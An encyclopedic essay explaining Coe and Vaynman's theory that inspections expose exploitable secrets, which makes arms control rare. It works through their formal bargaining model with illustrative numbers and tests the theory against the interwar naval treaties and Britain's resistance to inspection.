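# The transparency–security trade-off as an explanation for why arms control is rare

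## Why rivals arm when an agreement would be cheaper

The transparency–security trade-off is an explanation of why rival states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set it out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They argue that the more an inspection regime reveals about a state's compliance, the more it may reveal that a rival can exploit. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side can then be too dangerous for the other to allow, so both keep arming even though an agreement would have left them better off.

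### Cooperation between potential enemies

Arms control includes more than the Cold War treaties usually associated with the term. According to Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), the most widely used definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. As Vaynman quotes it in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a book-length study of such agreements, it covers all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that is meant to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it occurs, and reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Because the definition depends on the purpose of the cooperation, it includes agreements that remove no weapons, such as rules about where troops may be stationed and measures against accidental war.

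The definition assumes that the United States and the Soviet Union had common interests in military policy, the field where they seemed most opposed. Many Americans of the 1950s found this claim strange or even disloyal. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls it the fundamental postulate of arms control. Both sides can lose a war, in the sense that both would have been better off with some outcome other than fighting. Even in the Second World War, the two sides showed some restraint by not using poison gas.

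The rarity of arms control is puzzling only if rivals could gain from mutual restraint. Some scholars and officials reject that premise. They argue that a state that cares about its security will always prefer superiority or very strong defences, and that an agreement only writes down what powerful states already wanted to do. Vaynman describes this view but sets it aside.

### The cost of arming

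Coe and Vaynman adapt their puzzle about arming from the study of war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result beforehand instead of fighting. James Fearon made this argument in 1995, and it changed the question from why states fight to why they fail to find a bargain that would spare them the fight. Arming raises the same question. Weapons improve a state's prospects in war, which lets it press for better terms in a dispute, but the rivals could have agreed on those terms without anyone paying for the weapons.

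For example, two equally matched states might be dividing something worth 100. If each spends 10 on weapons, neither gains an advantage, so each still gets half and ends up with 40. If they agree not to arm, each keeps 50. Unequal states can also gain from an agreement. If an arms race would give one side 60 and the other 40, they can write that split into the agreement and save the combined 20 they would have spent on weapons.

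If anything, arming is harder to explain than war, as Coe and Vaynman point out, because war is rare and arming is widespread. Using the CIA World Factbook, they put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 per cent of world output. The latest figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), are $2.887 trillion, or $352 per person, and 2.5 per cent of output for 2025. Spending grew that year for the eleventh year in a row and was the highest SIPRI has recorded. The two dollar totals aren't comparable, because SIPRI also finds that spending grew by 41 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, so its own total for 2016 must have been far below $2.7 trillion. The shares are easier to compare, since SIPRI's figure for 2016 is also 2.2 per cent.

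Coe and Vaynman's online appendix lists other uses for the money and what they would cost. Lifting everyone above the World Bank's poverty line of $1.90 a day would cost at most $266 billion a year. Bed nets for everyone exposed to malaria who lacks one would cost about $5 billion, and finding and treating every case of HIV about $38 billion. Together with a 50 per cent increase in the world's research and development, these would cost less than $1.2 trillion, under half of what the world spent on its militaries in 2016. The comparison favours arms control, because no likely set of treaties would free half of all military budgets, and Coe and Vaynman concede that some military spending benefits the civilian economy. But a single arms race can be ruinously expensive. The most cited estimate of US spending on nuclear weapons during the Cold War is at least $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars.

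### How few agreements there are

States spend this much on arms but rarely agree to limit them. Vaynman catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify, or roughly two every three years worldwide. She remarks that this makes arms control "just somewhat more frequent than interstate war".

Her definition is also broad, covering any written agreement between two or more states that limits military capabilities or behaviour. It includes the terms that victors imposed on Germany in the Treaty of Versailles, demilitarised zones, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties need not be open enemies, since allies may later become opponents. Counting only agreements in which active rivals freely accept limits on their main weapons would give a smaller number. Whether 225 agreements should be called "rare"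 also depends on how many possible agreements were worth making, which is a harder question.

New START, the last treaty limiting the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. That left the two countries without a bilateral limit on offensive strategic arms for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). These three states account for just over half of the world's military spending, according to SIPRI.

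Unequal arsenals, as well as inspection, can be an obstacle to agreement. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives this gap as a reason why Beijing has less motive to accept limits. In principle, a bargain could allow for the gap with unequal ceilings or concessions on some other matter, just as the 60–40 split did in the example. But the rivals may disagree about what allowance would be fair, and the theory of the trade-off does not resolve that disagreement.

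### Why fear of cheating is not enough

The obvious explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat. If one of the two states that agreed not to arm secretly spends 10 on weapons while the other keeps its word, the cheat can demand 70 of the 100 and keep 60 after paying for the weapons. The honest state gets 30, less than the 40 it would have had in an open arms race. Each state would therefore rather arm than risk being deceived.

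Much of the scholarship on arming starts from a version of this fear. Recent theories assume that states have conflicting interests and can't fully observe each other's weapons programmes. Older work on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, argued that states could arm even without conflicting interests, because one peaceful state could not be sure the other was peaceful.

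Coe and Vaynman accept that the fear of secret arming is real, since states routinely hide what they build, but they argue that hiding is a choice. Inspectors cannot check a government's resolve, its willingness to bear the losses of a fight, because it exists only in the minds of a few people. Weapons programmes, however, need factories, test sites and bases, and a state that wants to prove it is keeping an agreement can let its rival inspect them. If necessary, it can let inspectors go anywhere at any time without notice, which makes detecting a violation almost certain.

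Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the other side can see it. Suppose the honest state in the example sees the first weapons being built and immediately matches them. The cheat then ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it had under the agreement. The honest state also gets 40, the same as if it had never signed. Neither side has to trust the other, and it doesn't matter whether one of them plans conquest. The fear of secret cheating therefore explains why an agreement needs monitoring, but not why states refuse monitoring that would save them so much money.

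Vaynman notes that exchanging written reports is a fairly cheap way to monitor an agreement, while frequent inspections, additional satellites and permanently installed equipment cost considerably more. Coe and Vaynman allow that monitoring could in theory be expensive enough to prevent a deal, but they suspect that this rarely happens, because the budget for inspectors is typically negligible next to the cost of an arms race or a war. They haven't measured this, but it is plausible given how much arms races and wars cost.

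### What else an inspector learns

The transparency–security explanation is that inspectors see more than the thing they came to check. Suppose a state has promised to keep a banned weapon off one of its military bases. To confirm this, its rival's inspectors have to walk through the base, and on the way they learn what other forces are stationed there and how to attack it more effectively. The inspection that verifies the promise therefore also gives the rival a military advantage. If that advantage is large enough, the rival may do better to use it than to keep honouring the agreement.

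In the invented example, suppose the inspectors learn enough for their government to win 65 of the 100 in a renewed arms race. After spending 10 on weapons, it would have 55, more than the 50 it gets from the agreement. The inspected state would have 25, less than the 40 it could have had by refusing inspection and arming from the start. A government that expects this refuses inspection even if it intends to comply, and its rival, unable to check, refuses the agreement. Coe and Vaynman turn this reasoning into a formal model with exact conditions for when a deal can survive.

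The danger depends on who is watching and how. Unilateral monitoring is watching a rival without its cooperation: photographing its territory from satellites, running spies, intercepting its communications or reading its newspapers. Cooperative monitoring needs the consent of the state being watched, and includes inspections, written declarations, agreed overflights and on-site sensors. The two overlap a little, because Coe and Vaynman also count it as cooperation when a state agrees to carry out certain activities where the other side's intelligence services can see them.

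In a closed deal, the parties check compliance by unilateral monitoring alone. An open deal adds cooperative monitoring. States spy on each other with or without an agreement, so a closed deal exposes no additional secrets. An open deal exposes collateral information, which is everything an inspector learns beyond whether the inspected state is complying.

The word "collateral" comes from a 1951 CIA estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix. The agency was considering a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count and verify each other's armed forces. It expected each side to also learn about subjects the count did not cover, such as the other's economic conditions, weapons quality, training standards and equipment maintenance. The agency thought the United States would gain more of this general knowledge because Soviet society was so closed, but that detailed inspection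 would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily" on atomic research. It described the two American aims, forcing the most disclosure from Moscow and risking the least at home, as "largely contradictory". It recommended limits on inspection, although it regarded unrestricted inspection as the only way to ensure full Soviet disclosure.

Soviet officials raised the same difficulty in a disarmament proposal they submitted to the United Nations in 1959. Inspectors needed access to military sites, they observed, but a state that was still armed had reason to fear how others would use what the inspectors found. Vaynman records that in 1988 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, told colleagues preparing for another treaty that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they demanded against its effect on American security. Some of the field's founders had also worried about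 this. In a 1961 definition that Arms Control Wonk reprints, Donald Brennan wanted arms control to reduce existing dangers by more than "the amount of risk introduced by the control measures themselves".

Officials worried about collateral information, but that does not prove the worry prevented agreements. Governments have many reasons to dislike foreign inspectors, and they may cite secrecy because it is a respectable one. The theory does make predictions that can be tested against the historical record. Coe and Vaynman expect a closed deal where unilateral monitoring is good enough to deter cheating. Where it is not, they expect an open deal if inspectors would learn little of military value, and no deal if inspectors would learn a lot, however much money both sides would save.

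## A model of when no inspection is both sufficient and safe

The formal version of the theory is a bargaining game between two states, A and B. In each period they divide a disputed stake worth 1, which could be territory, influence or a mixture of issues. State B may try to build new weapons, and state A tries to find out whether it is. Coe and Vaynman let only B arm in the main version and let both states arm in an extension.

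### The order of moves

Every period follows the same sequence:

1. A either starts a conflict or offers B a share of the stake.
2. If A makes an offer, B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in weapons. One period's investment costs $k$ and produces the new weapons with probability $\lambda$.
4. If the investment fails, A may still learn of it at the start of the next period. The chance is $\tau_c$ if B was closed and $\tau_o$ if B was open, with $\tau_o \ge \tau_c$.

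Conflict ends the game, whether A starts it or B brings it on by rejecting an offer. Conflict here means any costly step A might take to preserve its power, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of its own. A does not need to detect a successful investment, because B will reveal its new weapons to get a better offer. After that, the two states only bargain.

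Both states know the value, $W$, that each would get from conflict. It depends on whether B has the new weapons (subscript $n$) and, if it does not, on whether B is open ($o$) or closed ($c$). New weapons make conflict better for B and worse for A. Openness can make it better for A and worse for B, so $W_o^A \ge W_c^A$ and $W_o^B \le W_c^B$. These two inequalities represent the trade-off in the model.

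Coe and Vaynman give only the algebra. The numbers below are illustrative, and they show how the conditions work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Weight on a payoff one period away | 0.9 |
| $\lambda$ | Chance that one period's investment succeeds | 0.2 |
| $k$ | Cost of one period's investment | 0.3 |
| $\tau_c$ | Chance of detecting a failed investment when B is closed | 0.2 |
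| $W_n^B$ | B's conflict value once newly armed | 8.5 |
| $W_c^B$ | B's conflict value when closed and not newly armed | 4.5 |
| $W_c^A$ | A's conflict value against that closed B | 4.6 |

With these numbers, the stake is worth $1/(1-\delta) = 10$ over the whole game. Conflict destroys 0.9 of this and leaves the two states a combined 9.1.

### What happens without an agreement

The model is only interesting if B would arm when nothing stopped it. That requires the cost of investing to be less than the expected gain, or $k < \delta\lambda(W_n^B - W_c^B)$. Here the cost is 0.3 and the expected gain is 0.72.

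Under Proposition 1, B then stays closed and invests whenever it gets the chance, and A either tolerates this or responds with conflict. A might fight both to prevent a loss of power and to avoid B's repeated spending, which leaves less for the two states to share. In the example, B would spend an average of 1.07 on its attempts, discounted to the present. Peace would leave 8.93 to divide, but fighting would leave 9.1, so the two states fight even though an agreement would let them share the full 10.

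B stays closed because openness would improve A's prospects in a conflict, not to hide its weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman point out in the appendix that A already expects B to arm, so there is nothing to conceal. In the model, a state can therefore have good reason to keep inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming.

### When unilateral monitoring is enough

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers B a larger share than it would otherwise have to. If A catches B investing, or if A cuts its offer, both go back to what they would have done without a deal. Proposition 2 gives the condition for a closed deal, in which A relies on unilateral monitoring:

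$$\delta[\lambda + \tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,[W_n^B - V_c^B]$$

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons, compared with what B gets if the deal collapses ($V_c^B$), minus the cost of investing. $S$ is the surplus, the total the two states save by having a deal. A can offer B at most $S$ as a reward for complying, because A would do better without the deal if it gave away more. B loses the reward if its investment succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A detects it. The bracketed term is the combined chance of those two events.

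In the example, the surplus is 0.9 and the temptation is 0.42. The condition becomes $0.81(0.2 + 0.8\tau_c) \ge 0.42$, so the transparency requirement is that A detect a failed investment at least 40 per cent of the time. A's actual chance of detecting one is 20 per cent, so the closed deal fails.

Another way to see the failure is to add up the least each state needs, which comes to 10.40 when there is only 10 to share. A needs at least 4.6, because it could get that by fighting. B needs at least 5.80, because with any less it would do better to arm secretly. Arming secretly reduces B's payoff by 0.3 and gives it a 20 per cent chance of getting 8.5, a 16 per cent chance of failing, being found out and getting 4.5, and a 64 per cent chance of failing unnoticed and keeping the deal.

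If better satellites raise A's chance of detecting secret arming to 50 per cent, such arming becomes less attractive to B, which then needs only 5.28. A still needs 4.6, and the total of 9.88 fits within the 10 available, so the deal works without any inspector entering B's territory. More generally, by Corollary 1, a closed deal requires unilateral monitoring that is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat.

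The temptation depends partly on what the deal forbids. A state that already understands nuclear technology can build a bomb quickly, so an agreement banning one needs closer monitoring. Limiting the same state to a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred. In the example, if the new weapons raised B's conflict value to 7.5 instead of 8.5, the transparency requirement would fall from 40 to 12 per cent, and A's original monitoring would be enough.

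### Why inspection would always work without the trade-off

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can open itself to inspection. Suppose first that inspectors learn nothing militarily useful. By Corollary 2, a deal is then always possible, and detection never has to be perfect. In the example, any inspection regime that catches at least 40 per cent of failed investments is sufficient.

Coe and Vaynman call this result "remarkably counterintuitive" because it holds however strongly B is tempted to cheat. B might be able to build a decisive weapon quickly and A might be slow to respond, but both would be equally true without a deal. With perfect inspection, signing therefore leaves A no weaker, and both states save money while the agreement lasts.

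This argument depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that $k$ and $\lambda$ are small and B can make only modest progress before A can react. Their proof lets both quantities become as small as necessary. If one period's work can produce a decisive weapon, even perfect detection may come too late. Suppose A's conflict value in the example were 5.2 instead of 4.6, so that conflict destroyed only 0.3. B would need 4.97 to refrain from arming even if A were certain to detect a failed attempt. The two states would then need 10.17 in total, so no deal would be possible. Corollary 2 is therefore most convincing for weapons that take many visible steps to build.

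### Why inspection can be too dangerous

When the trade-off exists, A may prefer to attack or arm while it can use what its inspectors have learned. A would like to promise not to, but nothing enforces that promise after the inspections. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Proposition 3 therefore sets two conditions for an open deal. The first has the same form as the condition for a closed deal:

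$$\delta[\lambda + \tau_o(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,[W_n^B - V_p^B]$$

The chance of detection is now $\tau_o$. If A catches B, B gets $V_p^B$ and may now have to fight a better-informed A. If they fight, $V_p^B$ equals $W_o^B$, and the surplus $S$ is 10 minus both states' conflict values under openness. If A would gain nothing by attacking an open B, the punishment is the same as in a closed deal.

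The second condition covers a form of cheating that does not arise in a closed deal. B can expel the inspectors and then arm. A sees this happen and ends the deal, but B is closed again by the time a conflict starts. For a deal to survive, the total value must be large enough to keep B from doing this and to keep A from exploiting B's openness:

$$1 + \delta W_o^A - k + \delta[\lambda W_n^B + (1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

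The 1 at the start is the current period's stake, which the two states divide before B expels anyone. As inspection becomes more revealing, $W_o^A$ rises and the inequality eventually fails. The highest level of openness that satisfies it is the security requirement, $\overline{\tau_o}$. By Corollary 3, when unilateral monitoring is too weak, an open deal is possible only if the transparency requirement is no higher than the security requirement ($\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau_o}$).

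Suppose that openness moves conflict value from B to A at a constant rate $a$, so that $W_o^A = 4.6 + a(\tau_o - 0.2)$ and $W_o^B = 4.5 - a(\tau_o - 0.2)$. Raising detection $\tau_o$ from 20 to 30 per cent would then move $0.1a$ from B to A.

| Rate $a$ | Lowest detection that deters B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Open deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | No limit | Yes |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.63 | Yes |
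| 2 | 0.65 | 0.42 | No |

When $a$ is 1, a deal is possible at any level of detection from 47 to 63 per cent. At 55 per cent, the two states could split the stake evenly and get 5 each. A could get 4.95 by exploiting what it has learned, so it prefers the deal. B needs at least 4.97 to let the inspectors stay and at least 4.99 to refrain from arming in secret, so it prefers the deal too.

Perfect inspection would lead A to abandon this agreement. It would raise A's conflict value to 5.4, but B needs at least 4.97, which leaves at most 5.03 for A. A government that insists on perfect inspection may therefore be giving up an agreement that would have worked with less.

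When the rate $a$ is 2, inspection has to catch at least 65 per cent of failed investments to deter B, but catching more than 42 per cent gives A too much, so no level of openness meets both requirements. Some level does meet both when $a$ is below about 1.36.

The trade-off also raises the transparency requirement, from 0.40 to 0.47 and then 0.65. As A's prospects in a conflict improve, A has to receive more under the deal. That leaves less to reward B for complying, while the prize for successful cheating stays at 8.5.

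### What makes the trade-off mild or severe

The rate $a$ stands for two separate facts: how intrusive inspection must be to reach a given chance of detection, and how much of what the inspectors then see would be useful to a rival.

The weapon largely determines how intrusive inspection must be. Inspectors have to visit more places, more often and more closely if the weapon is small, if a state can build or deploy it quickly at many sites, or if it looks like something civilian. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear bomb, with a ban only on turning that material into a weapon. Making the material takes reactors, reprocessing plants or enrichment plants, which are usually large, few and slow, and their work is hard to disguise. A state can turn the material into a weapon quickly and on a small scale at any of its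 military bases, and pass the work off as ordinary explosives testing. Checking the second ban would therefore mean inspecting many more military sites.

The information a rival could use depends on what else is at those sites. If civilian companies own them and a free press already reports on the country's economy and armed forces, inspectors have little left to discover. If the army runs them and also protects the government from its own people, inspectors might learn about the quality of other weapons, corruption, economic weakness or dissent among officers. The same inspection can therefore be safe for one state and dangerous for another. In later work with another co-author, Vaynman describes similar differences between technologies in terms of distinguishability (how easily one can tell military uses from civilian ones) and integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use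 a technology).

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. In the model, this would raise $\tau_o$ and leave both conflict values unchanged. But each side would have to trust the third party. The monitoring state could fear that the third party would cover up a violation, and the inspected state could fear that its rival's spies had infiltrated the third party. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements with each other more easily, because each can learn more about the other without inspections.

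### How much depends on the simplifications

The model leaves out false alarms. A may miss a violation, but it never receives evidence of one that did not happen. Coe and Vaynman argue that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, although a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain. In the example, however, if every alarm ended the closed deal for good, even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each period would raise the transparency requirement from 40 to 47 per cent. A 5 per cent chance would raise it to 75 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance even certain detection of real violations would not be enough. Governments can reduce the problem by asking for an explanation before they retaliate. But where civilian and military activity look alike, false alarms could prevent an agreement even if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful.

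Inspection is also free in the model. Coe and Vaynman say that adding a cost would not qualitatively change their results unless it were high enough to make a deal impossible. That threshold depends on how much of the stake a deal leaves unclaimed. When $a$ is 1, the example leaves at most 0.07 of the 10 unclaimed, so inspection costing 1 per cent of the stake each period would prevent the deal.

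Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes the opposite simplification in a game where monitoring uses up resources but exposes no secrets. Two countries consider a pause in developing advanced AI. The pause can hold as long as each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to deter cheating. In Gan's illustrative calibration, this condition holds for nearly 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan notes that the game leaves out the security risk of transparency. A complete account would include both the cost and the risk, since more inspectors could make an agreement both more expensive and more dangerous.

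In the extension of the model, both states can arm and both can accept inspection. Coe and Vaynman find that a closed deal then needs a surplus large enough to reward both states for complying:

$$\delta S \;\ge\; \frac{-k_A + \delta\lambda_A[V_{nA}^A - V_c^A]}{\lambda_A + \tau_c^A(1-\lambda_A)} + \frac{-k_B + \delta\lambda_B[V_{nB}^B - V_c^B]}{\lambda_B + \tau_c^B(1-\lambda_B)}$$

Each fraction is one state's temptation to cheat divided by the probability that its cheating is detected. The terms $V_{nA}^A$ and $V_{nB}^B$ are what each state would get if it alone acquired the new weapons.

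In the extension, mutual inspection does not solve the security problem. Each side's discoveries don't offset the other's, because a state that plans to attack can expel the other side's inspectors first and still use what its own inspectors have learned. An open deal exists if the trade-off is mild enough for both states, but not if it is severe for either.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that arming is all-or-nothing. They expect similar results if B could choose how much to arm, but they don't prove it. Their assumption that the level of openness is fixed in advance is easier to defend. If the two states could bargain over where inspectors go and how much notice they give, they could look for a level between the two limits, but no such level exists when the limits cross.

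The model also assumes that information from inspections never helps the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state would already have revealed anything it would benefit from revealing. This seems right for facts a state can demonstrate without help, but it is less obvious for strengths that a rival would believe only after its own inspectors had seen them.

A larger limitation is that the model shows when a deal is possible but doesn't establish that states will make one. Under the corollaries, a deal "will occur" when the conditions hold. The proofs show that such a deal would be stable once made, but according to the appendix, the outcome without a deal is always stable too. Two states could therefore keep arming even though an acceptable inspection regime exists, because neither expects the other to keep an agreement. The model explains why some agreements are impossible better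 than it predicts which ones governments will sign.

The model also assumes that each state knows how strongly the other is tempted to cheat, an assumption Vaynman drops in *Enemies in Agreement*. States that are sure a rival would cheat sign nothing. If political upheaval in the rival state makes them less sure, an agreement may become worth the risk, but only with extensive monitoring. States that were confident of each other's restraint respond to new doubts by turning an informal understanding into a formal agreement with light reporting. An agreement can thus become possible even if the weapons and the means of inspecting them stay the same.

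### Earlier theories of arming

The model combines two existing explanations for war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that rational states can fail to find a peaceful bargain for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the second problem causes the first. A cannot commit to not exploiting inspections, so B refuses them, and A therefore lacks reliable information about B's arming.

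Robert Powell's 1993 model of arming showed how the cost of weapons, and the shifts in power they bring, could lead states to arm or to fight to stop a rival from arming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, added that the outcome depends on how well a rival can see a state's investment in arms. If the rival can see it perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. Otherwise, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and present the result as an accomplished fact, and a rival that expects this may attack without conclusive evidence. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled how this uncertainty unfolds over time. One state watches another's nuclear programme imperfectly and, without an agreement, waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Coe and Vaynman add an explanation of why the uncertainty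 persists when the arming state could remove it by letting inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman also reinterpret models in which arming appears to be fully visible, such as Powell's and the one in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). In Fearon's model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and they can limit their military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows. Coe and Vaynman observe that each state in these models can complete some arming before the other sees it and reacts, and they regard this as equivalent to imperfect monitoring. The equivalence holds if better inspection would give the other state time to react. If the delay comes from the time it takes to build a response, inspection cannot remove it, and the danger of a sudden shift in power could rule out an agreement even between states with no secrets to protect.

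## Warships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

Between the two world wars, the great powers negotiated over ships, armies and aircraft but agreed to limit only ships. Coe and Vaynman use this contrast to test their theory. They argue that governments could count a rival's large warships without its help, but could check limits on armies and aircraft only through inspections that would have exposed military weaknesses. The evidence for the claim about warships is strong, as is the evidence that Britain resisted inspection to hide its weaknesses. But Germany and France also disagreed about how strong each should be, which inspection could not have settled.

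### The naval limits

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the first naval treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. It dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of each fleet. It capped the total tonnage of the capital ships each country could build as replacements and, separately, the total tonnage of its aircraft carriers (UK Treaty Series, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924).

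| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years from November 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan had to scrap most of those they were already building. Cruisers and other smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a country could build as many of them as it liked.

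The London treaty of 1930 extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936, although France and Italy could still build some that the earlier treaty had allowed. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to scrap nine more capital ships between them or remove much of the ships' armament. The treaty limited most submarines to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns.

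### Why battleships needed no inspectors

Capital ships were huge, and shipyards usually built them in the open over several years. Spies and newspapers could therefore report a new one long before it was ready to fight, giving rivals time to respond. Coe and Vaynman show that officials understood this. The Americans regarded a capital ship as "easy to count and difficult to hide", and the French thought a country could hardly lay a keel without the world knowing. The Admiralty, Britain's naval ministry, wrote in 1932 that nobody needed to inspect the number of ships or the size of their guns, because "there can be no real doubt as to the facts".

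There were also few ships to watch. The Washington treaty listed the 70 capital ships that the five navies would keep at first. A country could not secretly add capital ships by converting merchant ships. The treaty let governments strengthen merchant ships' decks for guns of up to 6 inches, but such a ship would have been no match for a battleship. Outside observers therefore had a good enough chance of detecting cheating to support a closed deal, as satellites later did with missile silos.

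The Washington and London treaties both required written declarations, which Coe and Vaynman count as cooperation, so their claim that the treaties contained no cooperative monitoring isn't quite right. Under the Washington treaty, a government replacing a capital ship or carrier had to tell the others when it authorised the new ship, laid its keel and completed it. It also had to report the ship's displacement, length, beam and draught. The London treaty required similar reports on most smaller warships within a month. Foreign observers could compare these reports with what they saw in the shipyards, and the reports revealed little that a rival could exploit. They make the treaties slightly less "closed", but they don't contradict the theory.

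A bigger difficulty for the explanation is that the Washington treaty set no limit on the number of submarines. In 1921 a British official expected the Admiralty to learn of any new submarine before long, just as it would of a battleship. Good monitoring made a limit possible, but a limit also required governments to want one.

### Soldiers and aircraft that were hard to count

A count of serving soldiers was a poor guide to an army's wartime size, because countries with conscription had many trained civilians whom they could quickly call back. In 1921 British officials expected German planners to keep preparing to organise large numbers of men for as long as Germany had men of military age. The officials had a similar concern about France, where conscription also gave the air force a ready supply of skilled mechanics in an emergency.

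Military aircraft were hard to distinguish from civilian ones. A factory that made commercial aircraft could soon make military ones, and an air force could turn airliners into bombers. The United States rejected direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian industry ended and military use began. Aerial photographs helped governments estimate how many aircraft a rival had in service, but not how many it held in reserve or could build during a war.

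Even a shipment of engines could raise the problem. Time magazine reported in the 1930s that Britain had sold Germany 80 Armstrong Siddeley aircraft engines. The French embassy suggested that Germany could easily put such powerful engines in bombers, and the British government replied curtly.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to monitor by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Nobody would then have needed to tell an army lorry from a civilian one. But the ban would also have deprived every economy of motor transport, which may have been more than the powers would accept.

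### The supervision of Germany

Inspectors had already tried to check limits on land and air forces in Germany. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German armaments after the First World War, and the Allies decided on "constant supervision" to enforce it. Among other things, their inspectors had to distinguish civil from military aviation.

Coe and Vaynman argue that this supervision worked and that British and French officials believed it did. At the Washington conference, French representatives acknowledged its success. As the Allies withdrew their inspectors during the 1920s, British officials worried about whether they could still tell if Germany was complying.

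But the French made that acknowledgement in 1921–22, when the supervision was still new. By 1933, according to Davies (2004), *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, they were complaining that Germany had evaded the Versailles limits for a decade. Some of that evasion probably happened while Allied inspectors were still in the country. The Allies had also imposed the inspections on a defeated enemy that, unlike Britain or France, could not refuse them. The German case is good evidence that officials considered intrusive inspection useful, but weaker evidence that inspection could have verified a general agreement among the great powers.

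### Why Britain did not want inspectors

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. France would not agree to limits on land or air forces without inspection, because it wanted to be sure that Germany remained weaker. A general agreement on these terms would have brought inspectors to Britain too.

The Admiralty explained its objections in the same 1932 memorandum that dismissed the need to inspect ships. Inspectors might discover how much war material Britain held, and some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level". The Admiralty considered this acceptable only while other countries did not know. Details of the stocks might also reveal parts of Britain's defence plans.

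Ministers discussed the problem on 19 June 1933, when the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". According to the minutes, the ministers were especially worried about France, which Britain had promised to protect against a German attack in the Treaty of Locarno of 1925. They feared that permanent inspection would show the French that this guarantee was "of no use at all".

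This is direct evidence of a government resisting inspection to protect military secrets, although it doesn't quite match the formal model, in which neither state is mistaken about the other's strength. Other countries thought Britain was stronger than it was, and inspection would have corrected them. Ministers worried most about the reaction of a country that Britain had promised to defend.

American officials similarly expected the United States to lose more from what foreign inspectors learned than it would gain from inspecting others. In particular, they did not want the Japanese to learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Inspectors would have had reason to examine those defences, because the Washington treaty prohibited new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted that prohibition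 without inspection, even though remote islands were presumably harder to watch than shipyards. This part of the treaty fits the theory less well than the limits on battleships do.

The American position later changed, at least in public. In a May 1933 speech reproduced on ibiblio, the American delegation offered to take part in "effective, automatic, and continuous supervision" of disarmament.

British resistance lasted longer, although accounts of it differ. Davies writes that in September 1933 Britain accepted a French proposal to test a system of supervision for four years. In November, however, the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that the government had never made such a pledge. Several states had put forward suggestions "for consideration, but nothing more", according to Hansard (1933). In December the American delegate in Geneva, Hugh Wilson, reported that Britain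 had not yet agreed even in principle to automatic and regular inspection. He wrote in *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Acting Secretary of State* (1933) that the British also had "grave fears" about how much freedom the French wanted to give inspectors.

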